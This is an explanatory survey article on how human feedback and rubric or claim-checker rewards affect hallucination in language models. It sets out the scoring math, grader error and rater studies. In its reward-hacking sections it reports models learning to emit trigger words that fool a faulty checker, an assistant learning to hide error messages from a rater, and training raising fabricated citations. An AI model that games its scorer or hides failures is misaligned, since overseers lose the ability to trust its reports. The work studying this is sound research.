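# Human Feedback and Pre-Defined Criteria as Training Signals for Reducing Hallucination in Language Models

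## What the two training signals are

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write false text as fluently as true text. Researchers use the term hallucination for a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source it was given. Developers try to make hallucinations rarer by training the model further after it has learned to predict text. This further training requires a training signal, which is a number or label that marks some answers as better than others.

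Human feedback consists of the ratings, comparisons or error marks that people give to a model's answers. Pre-defined criteria are standards that people write in advance and software applies automatically, such as a checklist for each question or a rule that every claim must pass a fact check. The distinction is not sharp, because paid raters often follow long written instructions, doctors have written checklists for machines to apply, and under either signal another model usually does the scoring during training.

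### False statements and unsupported ones

A statement is factually correct if it is true, and faithful if a given document or reference answer supports it, whether or not it is true.

Suppose a test question asks for the capital of France, and the reference answer is "Paris". If a model answers "Paris, which lies on the Seine", its answer is factually correct but, under a strict reading, unfaithful, because the reference does not support the claim about the Seine.

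*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two criteria formally. Under faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if some claim contradicts the reference or some specific, checkable detail (a date, a name, a number) is false. When the correct answer is Paris, "Paris" is acceptable under both criteria and "Lyon" is a hallucination under both. "Paris, founded in 1887" is also a hallucination under both, because the date is invented. An answer that adds a true detail the reference does not support is a hallucination only under faithfulness.

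The right criterion depends on the task. Much of the early work concerned summaries, which are naturally judged against the source document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people mark content that was unfaithful to the source. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) pointed out that much of this content is true and that some of it is useful background. Still, a lawyer who wants a summary of one contract does not want it to include true facts about other contracts.

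Researchers have not settled on one definition of "hallucination." *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definition shifted as models moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing. It cites an argument that the term should cover only answers that fail to match the evidence the model should have used, and that factuality should be treated separately. The definition can also depend on whether the model presents a claim as fact. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on detecting hallucinations, annotators counted a fabricated claim as a hallucination if the model asserted it flatly, but counted a wrong answer given with hesitation as an ordinary error.

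A model can easily hallucinate less by abstaining or by lowering its coverage. Abstaining means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Coverage is the share of the required information that an answer supplies. A model that says very little will make few false statements, so a count of false statements is hard to interpret without some measure of what the model left out.

### How a reward changes a model

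A model's parameters are the billions of numbers that fix how probable each next piece of text is. A reward is the number that a training method gives an answer and teaches the model to increase. The basic loop goes like this:

1. The model answers the same question several times. It picks each piece of text partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A scorer gives each answer a reward.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly, so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable and answers with below-average rewards become less probable.

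Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of this loop, computes an "advantage" for each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes groups of 16 answers per question.

With four answers and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the higher-scoring answers get an advantage of +1 and the lower-scoring ones −1. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the learning signal fades. A scorer that cannot distinguish false answers from true ones can therefore leave the model with nothing to learn from, even if it does not reward falsehood.

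In this basic form, the reward is one number for the whole answer. If a 200-word answer loses reward because of one false date, the update makes all 200 words a little less probable, including the true ones. Training penalizes the date specifically only over many samples, as answers with the date keep scoring below similar answers without it.

This training pushes the model toward a high score, which is not quite the same as a good answer. A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without improving what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

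### From comparisons to a preference model

The human route usually starts with comparisons. A rater sees a prompt and two or more answers and says which is better. The reason for working this way, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. (People also give thumbs up or down, scores on a scale, or marks on particular passages, but comparisons are the common practice.)

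The standard method for training chatbots comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

People cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, which is where the preference model comes in. It is a second model, trained on the human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. It gives each answer a single number r, and the link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

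$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two numbers are equal, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. If A's number is higher by 1, it predicts that about 73% of raters will choose A, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the preference model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

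The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so no point on the scale means "true" or "free of false claims". Lambert makes a similar point about the data, noting that the chosen answer is better than the alternatives shown, but all of them may be wrong. The comparison also combines accuracy, tone, length and layout into one choice. Some early projects let raters express a preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced it to a binary label before training.

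Rater error can be random or systematic. Random error varies from person to person and averages out over many comparisons. It narrows the gap the preference model learns between a good answer and a bad one, but does not change which one ranks higher. Systematic error is error that raters share, for instance if most of them mistake the longer answer for the better one. More data does not remove it, and the preference model learns it as if it were quality.

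Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to raise the preference model's score, using a loop like the one above. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no new human labels. The quantity to maximize is roughly

$$r(\text{answer}) - \beta \times (\text{drift from the starting model})$$

where β sets how tight the leash is. The leash is there, according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, partly to keep the model near the kind of text on which the preference model is accurate. Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does without a separate preference model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

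### From a rubric to a score

Training on pre-defined criteria starts with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, fixed before scoring begins, for what an answer should or should not contain. An answer meets a presence criterion by including something, such as the correct diagnosis, and an absence criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim. For example, *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that review clinical evidence, uses an absence criterion to penalize fabricated citations.

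A language model called the grader (papers also say verifier or judge) reads the answer and returns a yes or no for each criterion. A formula then turns the verdicts into a reward. The version in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives desired properties positive weights and undesired ones negative weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

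The verdict g is 1 if the grader finds that the property holds and 0 otherwise. The first sum gives credit for desirable properties that are present, and the second for undesirable ones that are absent. The division puts every rubric's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

Small changes to this formula matter a good deal for hallucination. The version in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts the weight of each fault the grader finds, divides by the positive weights alone, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A response therefore loses points for committing an error but gains none for avoiding one. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, goes further by cancelling the credit from all the positive items when the response is confirmed to violate an avoidance item. The most permissive version is the fraction of criteria met, with equal weights.

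Whether a criterion's weight is positive or negative depends partly on its wording. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases its "pitfall" items positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so a response earns credit for the absence of an error. These items have a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones.

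Any weighted sum lets an answer make up for failing a critical item by passing several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, and it is why a single false claim can lower the score so little in a long rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues also observe that a check against a known answer, as used for mathematics, is a rubric with one item. Claim checking, which splits an answer into single claims and tests each against evidence, is also a one-item rubric. Its criterion is something like "every claim in the answer is true". The reward can be all-or-nothing, or it can be the share of claims that pass.

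Unlike most rubric items, this rule doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which falsehood will appear. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but then places Paris in Asia. The example rubric's only item was about the capital, so the answer got full marks. A claim checker would have extracted "Paris is in Asia" as a separate claim and tested it. But it would still need evidence to test against, which brings back the earlier ambiguity. Splitting an answer into claims settles what to check, as Valjakka and colleagues remark, but leaves open whether a claim must be true or must merely appear in the reference.

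### Who writes the standard, and who applies it

Choosing between human feedback and rubrics involves two decisions, though people often discuss it as a single choice between human and machine judgment. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good answer, and somebody or something has to apply that standard to particular answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) likewise separates the generator of a rubric from the evaluator that applies it in its formal description of the field.

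Human raters have rarely worked without a written standard. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, gave its labelers instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for every task and answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room. When criteria conflicted, their labelers put helpfulness to the user first in labeling training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. If a model trained on such labels is helpful but somewhat inaccurate, that probably reflects these priorities rather than human judgment itself.

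People often write the rubrics. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes HealthBench, a test of medical conversations in which physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation and a language model does the scoring. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, works the same way. Under its rules, rubric designers write each item as a complete sentence and can deduct up to 10 points for incorrect or misleading content. Machine-written rubrics are cheaper. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 items per question using a reference answer, while Yang and colleagues generate theirs from the question alone.

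| Who wrote the standard | People apply it | A model applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote one | Free preference: a chatbot user picks the better of two answers | A model gives an overall mark from 1 to 10 with no criteria |
| People | Rating by rules: Ouyang and colleagues, Valjakka and colleagues | Expert rubrics with a grader: HealthBench, *PanCanBench* |
| A model | Possible, but none of these projects does it | Machine-written rubrics with a grader: Gunjal and colleagues, Yang and colleagues |

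Some cases fit more than one category. *EvidenceAgentBench* uses rubrics that its author drafted and physicians are reviewing. Claim checking belongs with the expert rubrics because people wrote its one rule, but people can also apply that rule. Valjakka and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-4 split biographies into claims and the researchers then labeled each claim true or false by hand. For the DeepSeek-R1 model, DeepSeek used an earlier model of its own to judge pairs of answers, kept 66,000 pairs, and trained a reward model on them. This is the same procedure as RLHF, except that a model replaces the human raters.

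This distinction helps locate faults. When a false claim gets a high reward, either the standard didn't cover the error, which a better grader won't fix, or the grader missed it, which a longer rubric may not fix.

### One invented date

A model might write this biography: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and married the physicist Pierre Curie in 1893. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911." The only error is the year of the wedding, which was 1895. A second sample leaves out that year but is otherwise identical.

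A hurried rater comparing the two versions can't spot the error from the text alone, and looking up a wedding date takes time. Suppose one rater in ten checks and picks the second version, while the rest choose at random. Then 45% prefer the version with the invented date, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score about 0.2 below the other's, which is a weak signal in the right direction. Suppose instead that nobody checks and raters slightly favor the more specific answer, so that 60% prefer the invented date. Its score is then about 0.4 higher, and RLHF trains the model to supply dates whether or not they are real. These percentages are made up, but even a small shared preference for specific answers can reverse the signal.

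A presence-only rubric for Marie Curie's biography might have three items: her birth in Warsaw in 1867 (weight 1), her marriage to Pierre Curie (weight 1) and her two Nobel Prizes (weight 3). Both versions get full marks, so comparing them in GRPO provides no training signal about the marriage date. If the rubric also included the loosely worded item "says when she married", a grader that accepts any year would give the invented date extra reward.

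An absence criterion with weight −3, "gives a wrong year for the marriage", catches the error if the grader knows the right year or finds it in the rubric. Someone must also have thought of the marriage when writing the rubric.

The claim checker splits the first version into six claims (birthplace, birth year, marriage, year of marriage, and the two prizes) and finds five of them true. The second version has five claims, all true. The scores come out as follows, with a bare "I don't know" as a third answer:

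| Scoring method | Invented date | No date | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-only rubric | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With absence criterion, formula of Mahmoud and colleagues | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| With absence criterion, penalties subtracted | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With absence criterion as a veto | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claim checker, share of true claims | 0.83 | 1.00 | no claims to score |
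| Claim checker, all-or-nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows how much the choice of formula affects a model that can either guess or abstain. An all-or-nothing claim checker has one rule, which doesn't account for coverage, so it gives the same score to "I don't know", the single sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and a complete and accurate biography.

The checker's evidence affects the score as much as the formula does. If the checker works from a short encyclopedia entry that omits the wedding date, and counts every unsupported claim as a failure, it will mark both 1893 and 1895 as failures. A model trained on that score learns to leave the year out, even when it would have given the right one.

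## What each signal rewards in theory

A model that is unsure of a fact can state it anyway, leave it out, or say that it doesn't know. Training makes the option that earns the most reward more common, so we can roughly predict the effects of human feedback and pre-defined criteria by calculating how each would score the three options.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, makes the best-known argument of this kind. *Nature* published the revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the following May. The argument explains why models make false statements after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, and why later training doesn't get rid of them.

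### Errors from pretraining

A pretrained model will make some false statements even if its training text contained none. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues relate writing to an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements to sort come from the training distribution and are valid. The other half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can do this sorting: it labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

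$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

err is the chance that the model writes an error, and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model writes statements above the cutoff with how often the training distribution produces them. Pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

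A model that can't tell real birthdays from invented ones will write invented ones. For facts that follow no pattern, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Single appearances matter because, according to an estimator of Alan Turing's, the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new.

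The bound doesn't explain some familiar errors. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles are mentioned in many places, so few of them should be one-off facts. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

The theorem also allows a model to make no errors by always answering "I don't know". Such a model has a large δ and predicts text badly, so pretraining won't produce it. Moving a model toward abstention requires later training with a reward that favors it.

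### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A model with probability p of being right earns p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to grade chat answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score below an invented answer. Pre-defined criteria like these are therefore not necessarily safer than human feedback.

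Ranking models by accuracy can favor one that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, with 20.6% right against 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. Benchmarks are not training rewards, but developers use them to choose data, methods and models, and the same scoring applies when a right-or-wrong check supplies the reward directly.

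The remedy is an old one from school exams, a penalty for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and an error −t/(1−t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. Answering pays if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by (1−t) gives p(1−t) > (1−p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model that maximizes this score answers only when its chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 3 is misprinted as 2 in the preprint.) A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering when the penalty is 1 and loses 0.6 when it is 3.

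Scoring an abstention as t and an error as 0 creates the same incentive, because the two scoring rules differ only by a shift and a rescaling. GRPO standardizes the rewards, which removes both differences, so the two rules produce identical advantages.

The derivation assumes that the grader is always right, that every error is equally bad, and that the model has a usable estimate of p. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) restates the rule for a whole test. A model outscores one that always abstains exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold. Applying this version of the rule doesn't require access to the model's confidence.

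### Stating the rule in the question

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues mainly propose printing the scoring rule next to each question. They call this an "open rubric", meaning a stated penalty for wrong answers rather than a checklist of criteria. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong capacity limit for an elevator matters more than a wrong acronym. Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for setting a confidence threshold for answering. They want developers to add such rules to the popular benchmarks because separate hallucination tests rarely influence the leaderboards.

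They tested this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared about accuracy would have dropped the precaution. With a stated rule, it raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, Gemini's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55. The gains at zero penalty are weaker evidence, because there the procedure picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

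Stating a threshold doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Without the precaution, all four models scored worse at penalties of 3 and 9 than they would have by always abstaining. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, and that applying the best threshold to their stated confidence outside the model improved their scores.

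*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this most directly, on 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Larger models may do better, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds in all but one case.

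These results apply more to prompting than to training. A developer can put the penalty into the reward without stating it in the prompt, and then the model only has to learn one threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with unstated rules are closer to real use, because users rarely specify how confident they want the model to be before it answers.

### Is hallucination a matter of incentives at all?

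Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that rewards can't eliminate hallucination. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, continues text according to statistical patterns. In their view, it has no representation of what it knows, so it can't choose to withhold an answer, and rewards change only the style of its output. They conclude that eliminating hallucination requires an outside system that checks claims and forces the model to abstain.

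The preprint had already answered a general version of this with the example of a program that never hallucinates because it has a fixed database of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else. Vempala (2025), in a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, saw no reason in principle why later training couldn't bring the hallucination rate to zero. But the database example shows only that some system can avoid hallucinating, which Ackermann and Emanuilov accept, and not that rewards can train a transformer to do so.

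Moon's data suggest that models carry a signal of their own reliability that training could use, though the signal is imperfect. When the small models had to answer everything, they were right on 35% to 61% of questions. Moon then asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept only answers above 0.5. This kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. But when the method was calibrated on one set of questions and applied to another with a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining. So Ackermann and Emanuilov are probably wrong that an incentive has nothing to work on, but they have a point about guarantees.

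A second objection is a proof by Xu and colleagues, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), that no language model can match the truth on all inputs. But Kalai and colleagues count abstention as a valid response, so a model can avoid making a false statement even when no computer can answer the question. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, likewise states that accuracy will never reach 100% but that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

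### When the scorer misses false answers

The threshold rule assumes that the scorer catches every error, which neither human raters nor automatic graders do. As an illustration, suppose that a right answer earns 1 and an abstention 0. A false answer costs 1 if the scorer notices it and earns 1 if the scorer doesn't. The scorer notices with probability d, which is the same for all false answers, and never rejects a right one. The average reward for guessing is then

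$$p + (1-p)\big[(1-d) - d\big] = p + (1-p)(1-2d)$$

The expected score for guessing is positive as long as d, the share of false answers the scorer catches, is below 1/(2(1−p)), where p is the model's chance of being right. For a model with a 30% chance of being right, the limit is about 0.71, so a scorer that catches 70% of false answers would still reward it for guessing, even though 70% of its guesses are wrong. With perfect detection, the same penalty would make the model abstain whenever its chance of being right was below 50%.

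A larger penalty can make up for poor detection, up to a point. If scorers catch a false answer with probability d and penalize it by L, and it earns 1 when they miss it, its average reward is 1 − d(1+L). If only one scorer in ten checks, as in the Marie Curie example, even a penalty of 9 only lowers the average reward for an invented answer to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as abstaining.

Someone who writes a rubric can at least choose L, but a comparison between two answers doesn't include it. If raters compare a false answer with "I don't know", and only the fraction d who notice the error choose "I don't know", the false answer wins with probability 1−d. Its Bradley-Terry score is then higher by ln((1−d)/d), which is about 2.2 when d is 0.1. Developers can tell raters to treat errors as serious, but that instruction doesn't affect errors the raters don't notice.

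### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Asking more people helps if their errors are random. If each of three raters independently errs 20% of the time, a majority vote errs when at least two of them do:

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

A majority vote of three lowers the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and a vote of nine would lower it to about 2%. But voting raises the error rate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If each rater misses a convincing falsehood 60% of the time, the same formula gives a miss rate of 64.8% for a vote of three and about 73% for a vote of nine.

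Both illustrative calculations assume that raters judge independently once they see the answer. If all three always made the same mistakes, a vote would be no better than one rater. Automatic graders can come close to making the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on training with faulty graders, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

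*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors a little differently, for a single grader. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if that probability depends on the question or on something in the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

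Random errors in a right-or-wrong check mostly weaken the signal. Gupta and Joshi show that they multiply the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers by

$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}$$

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. A grader with rates of 30% and 10% has a J of 0.6. Right answers still earn more, so the model should learn the same thing more slowly. If J is negative, it learns the opposite.

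Experiments mostly agree. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model learning to write code reached a peak test reward of 0.869 when both rates were 30%, compared with 0.892 when both were 5%. These are mostly single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Gupta and Joshi cite an exception, a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

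J also describes only how right answers score against wrong ones. In the detection example above, a right answer scores higher than a wrong one whenever d is above zero, but an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer only when d is above 0.5. A grader could therefore be good enough to improve a model's arithmetic and still encourage it to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

### When a doubtful claim raises a rubric score

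With a rubric, the question of whether to guess comes up again for every item. A presence criterion might award w points for any claim of the right kind, true or not, while an absence criterion deducts v points for a false claim if the grader notices it. If the model's claim is true with probability q, and the grader notices a false claim with probability d, including the claim gains w points for certain and loses (1−q)dv points on average.

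With w = v = 5, q = 0.4 and d = 0.8, the gain is 5 and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.4. Including the claim therefore raises the expected score, even though the claim is more likely false than true, the grader is fairly good, and the penalty is as large as the credit. The penalty would have to exceed about 10.4 points before omitting the claim would score better.

The value of d depends on the rubric as well as the grader's skill, because the rubric needs an item that covers the falsehood. If the rubric's writers foresaw one falsehood in four, and the grader notices 80% of those, d is 0.2 and the expected loss falls to 0.6 points.

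The result depends heavily on the formula. The example below uses the same q and d and adds the claim to an answer that already has 20 rubric points, or five true claims. It assumes that the grader never rejects a true claim and that no upper or lower limit on the score applies.

| Scoring method | Average change from adding the claim |
|---|---|
| Rubric: credit for any such claim, penalty if noticed as false | +2.6 points |
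| Rubric: no credit and a penalty if noticed as false | +0.2 points |
| Rubric: a noticed falsehood cancels all credit | −7.0 points |
| Claim checker: share of claims that pass | −0.08 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Claim checker: all claims must pass | −0.48 on a scale of 0 to 1 |

In the second row, the grader withholds credit when it notices that the claim is false. This is an improvement, but the claim still earns a small reward on average.

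The veto in the third row deters guessing because the answer has a lot of other credit to lose. An answer with less than about 5.4 points of other credit would still gain from including the doubtful claim. A floor on the score has a similar weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a formula that never goes below zero, so adding false claims to an answer already at zero doesn't lower its score.

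Claim checkers, by contrast, tend to reward leaving claims out. Under the all-or-nothing rule, adding a claim can never raise the reward, so the safest answer is very short. When the reward is the share of claims that pass, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if that claim is more likely to pass than the answer's average claim. The doubtful claim passes 52% of the time, because the checker misses some false claims, so adding it would raise the expected reward for an answer in which only half of the claims pass.

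### Reward hacking as a prediction

These calculations hold d fixed, but d changes during training as the model's answers change. Suppose a scorer catches 90% of false answers on one kind of question and 20% on another, and the model has a 30% chance of being right on both. Under the +1, 0, −1 scheme above, guessing earns an average of −0.26 on the first kind and +0.72 on the second, so the model learns to abstain on the first and guess on the second, even if it has no information about the scorer. If the two kinds are equally common, an audit before training would put d at 55%, but after training the scorer catches only 20% of the false answers that remain.

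Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this kind of reward hacking by training small models to add and subtract decimals with an accurate checker into which they had built specific faults. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", a model learned to write Python-like code with an arbitrary number as the result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and its accuracy stopped improving early. The damage depended on whether the model produced the trigger often enough to learn it and on how much reward the trigger brought. The share of wrong answers that the checker accepted at the start didn't predict the damage.

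*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models human feedback from a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems better given that belief. In this model, RLHF selects the behavior that looks best to the rater. In the paper's example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the rater takes the absence of error messages as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide them.

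Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF produces suboptimal behavior, that behavior must show "deceptive inflation", "overjustification", or both. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the result more than they would under optimal behavior. In overjustification, the system gives up some real value to make a better impression. The proof already assumes unlimited comparison data and a rater who is consistent apart from random noise, so more data or more careful raters would not help.

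An invented reference that no rater looks up fits the first description. Modeling raters' beliefs better can sometimes recover the true values, but sometimes the feedback doesn't contain enough information to do so. Lang and colleagues analyze human raters, but the same logic should apply to an automatic grader that sees only the answer.

It is harder to establish whether reward hacking explains the hallucinations of real chatbots. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models from before and after the later training stages.

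The models were asked questions with well-known sources, obscure sources, or no sources at all. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before further training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the later versions but not in the original ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations and no information about whether they existed, preferred the later versions' output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

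All of this fits the reward-hacking account. But before collecting data, Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, and it wasn't. The later versions may instead be better at following instructions, including instructions to supply citations they don't have. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

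## Studies of human raters

Human feedback can discourage false claims only if raters notice enough of them, and adding raters helps only if they don't all miss the same ones. Researchers have tested both conditions by comparing raters' judgments with each other and with those of people who checked the same answers more carefully.

### What a quality score contains

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that false claims had little effect on overall quality scores. Paid online workers rated 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these texts, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by their own standards. A separate group checked for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar, acting outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable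 request, wrong format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. Using separate groups was useful because workers who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicted the first group's scores from the second group's error marks. Refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Four error types had no weight, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the data provide little evidence about their effects. A model trained on these scores would be penalized more for declining a reasonable request than for answering it wrongly.

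The regression covers only errors that workers noticed, and unreliable marks tend to shrink a factor's weight. So the low weight for factual errors could mean that people don't mind them much, or that the marks were unreliable. Some evidence supports the second explanation. As an attention check, the researchers included texts written for a different prompt, and workers correctly scored these lower 97% of the time. But workers also marked them as less factual, although pairing a text with the wrong prompt doesn't make it less true. A bad first impression seems to have influenced how workers judged factuality.

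### How to read an agreement score

Workers agreed best about refusals and worst about factual errors, with scores of 0.94 and 0.64 on a statistic called Gwet's AC1. Statistics of this kind correct for luck, because two raters who almost always answer "no error" will usually agree even if neither reads the text. They have the form

$$\frac{P_a - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where P_a is the observed share of agreement and P_e is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The more common versions, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, calculate P_e from how often raters choose each answer. For yes-or-no questions, AC1 sets P_e to 2π(1−π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers.

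These versions can give very different results when errors are rare. Suppose two raters read 100 texts, each marks five as false, and only one text is on both lists. They agree on 92 texts, which gives a kappa of 0.16 and an AC1 of 0.91. Raters can therefore have a high AC1 even if they seldom find the same error.

### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary the style of 1,500 generated texts. Some instructions were to write authoritatively and persuasively, others to sound cautious and unsure. To estimate the true error rate, the three researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each error type. The table shows the share of texts with a factual error, excluding refusals.

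| Instruction to the model | Marked by workers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

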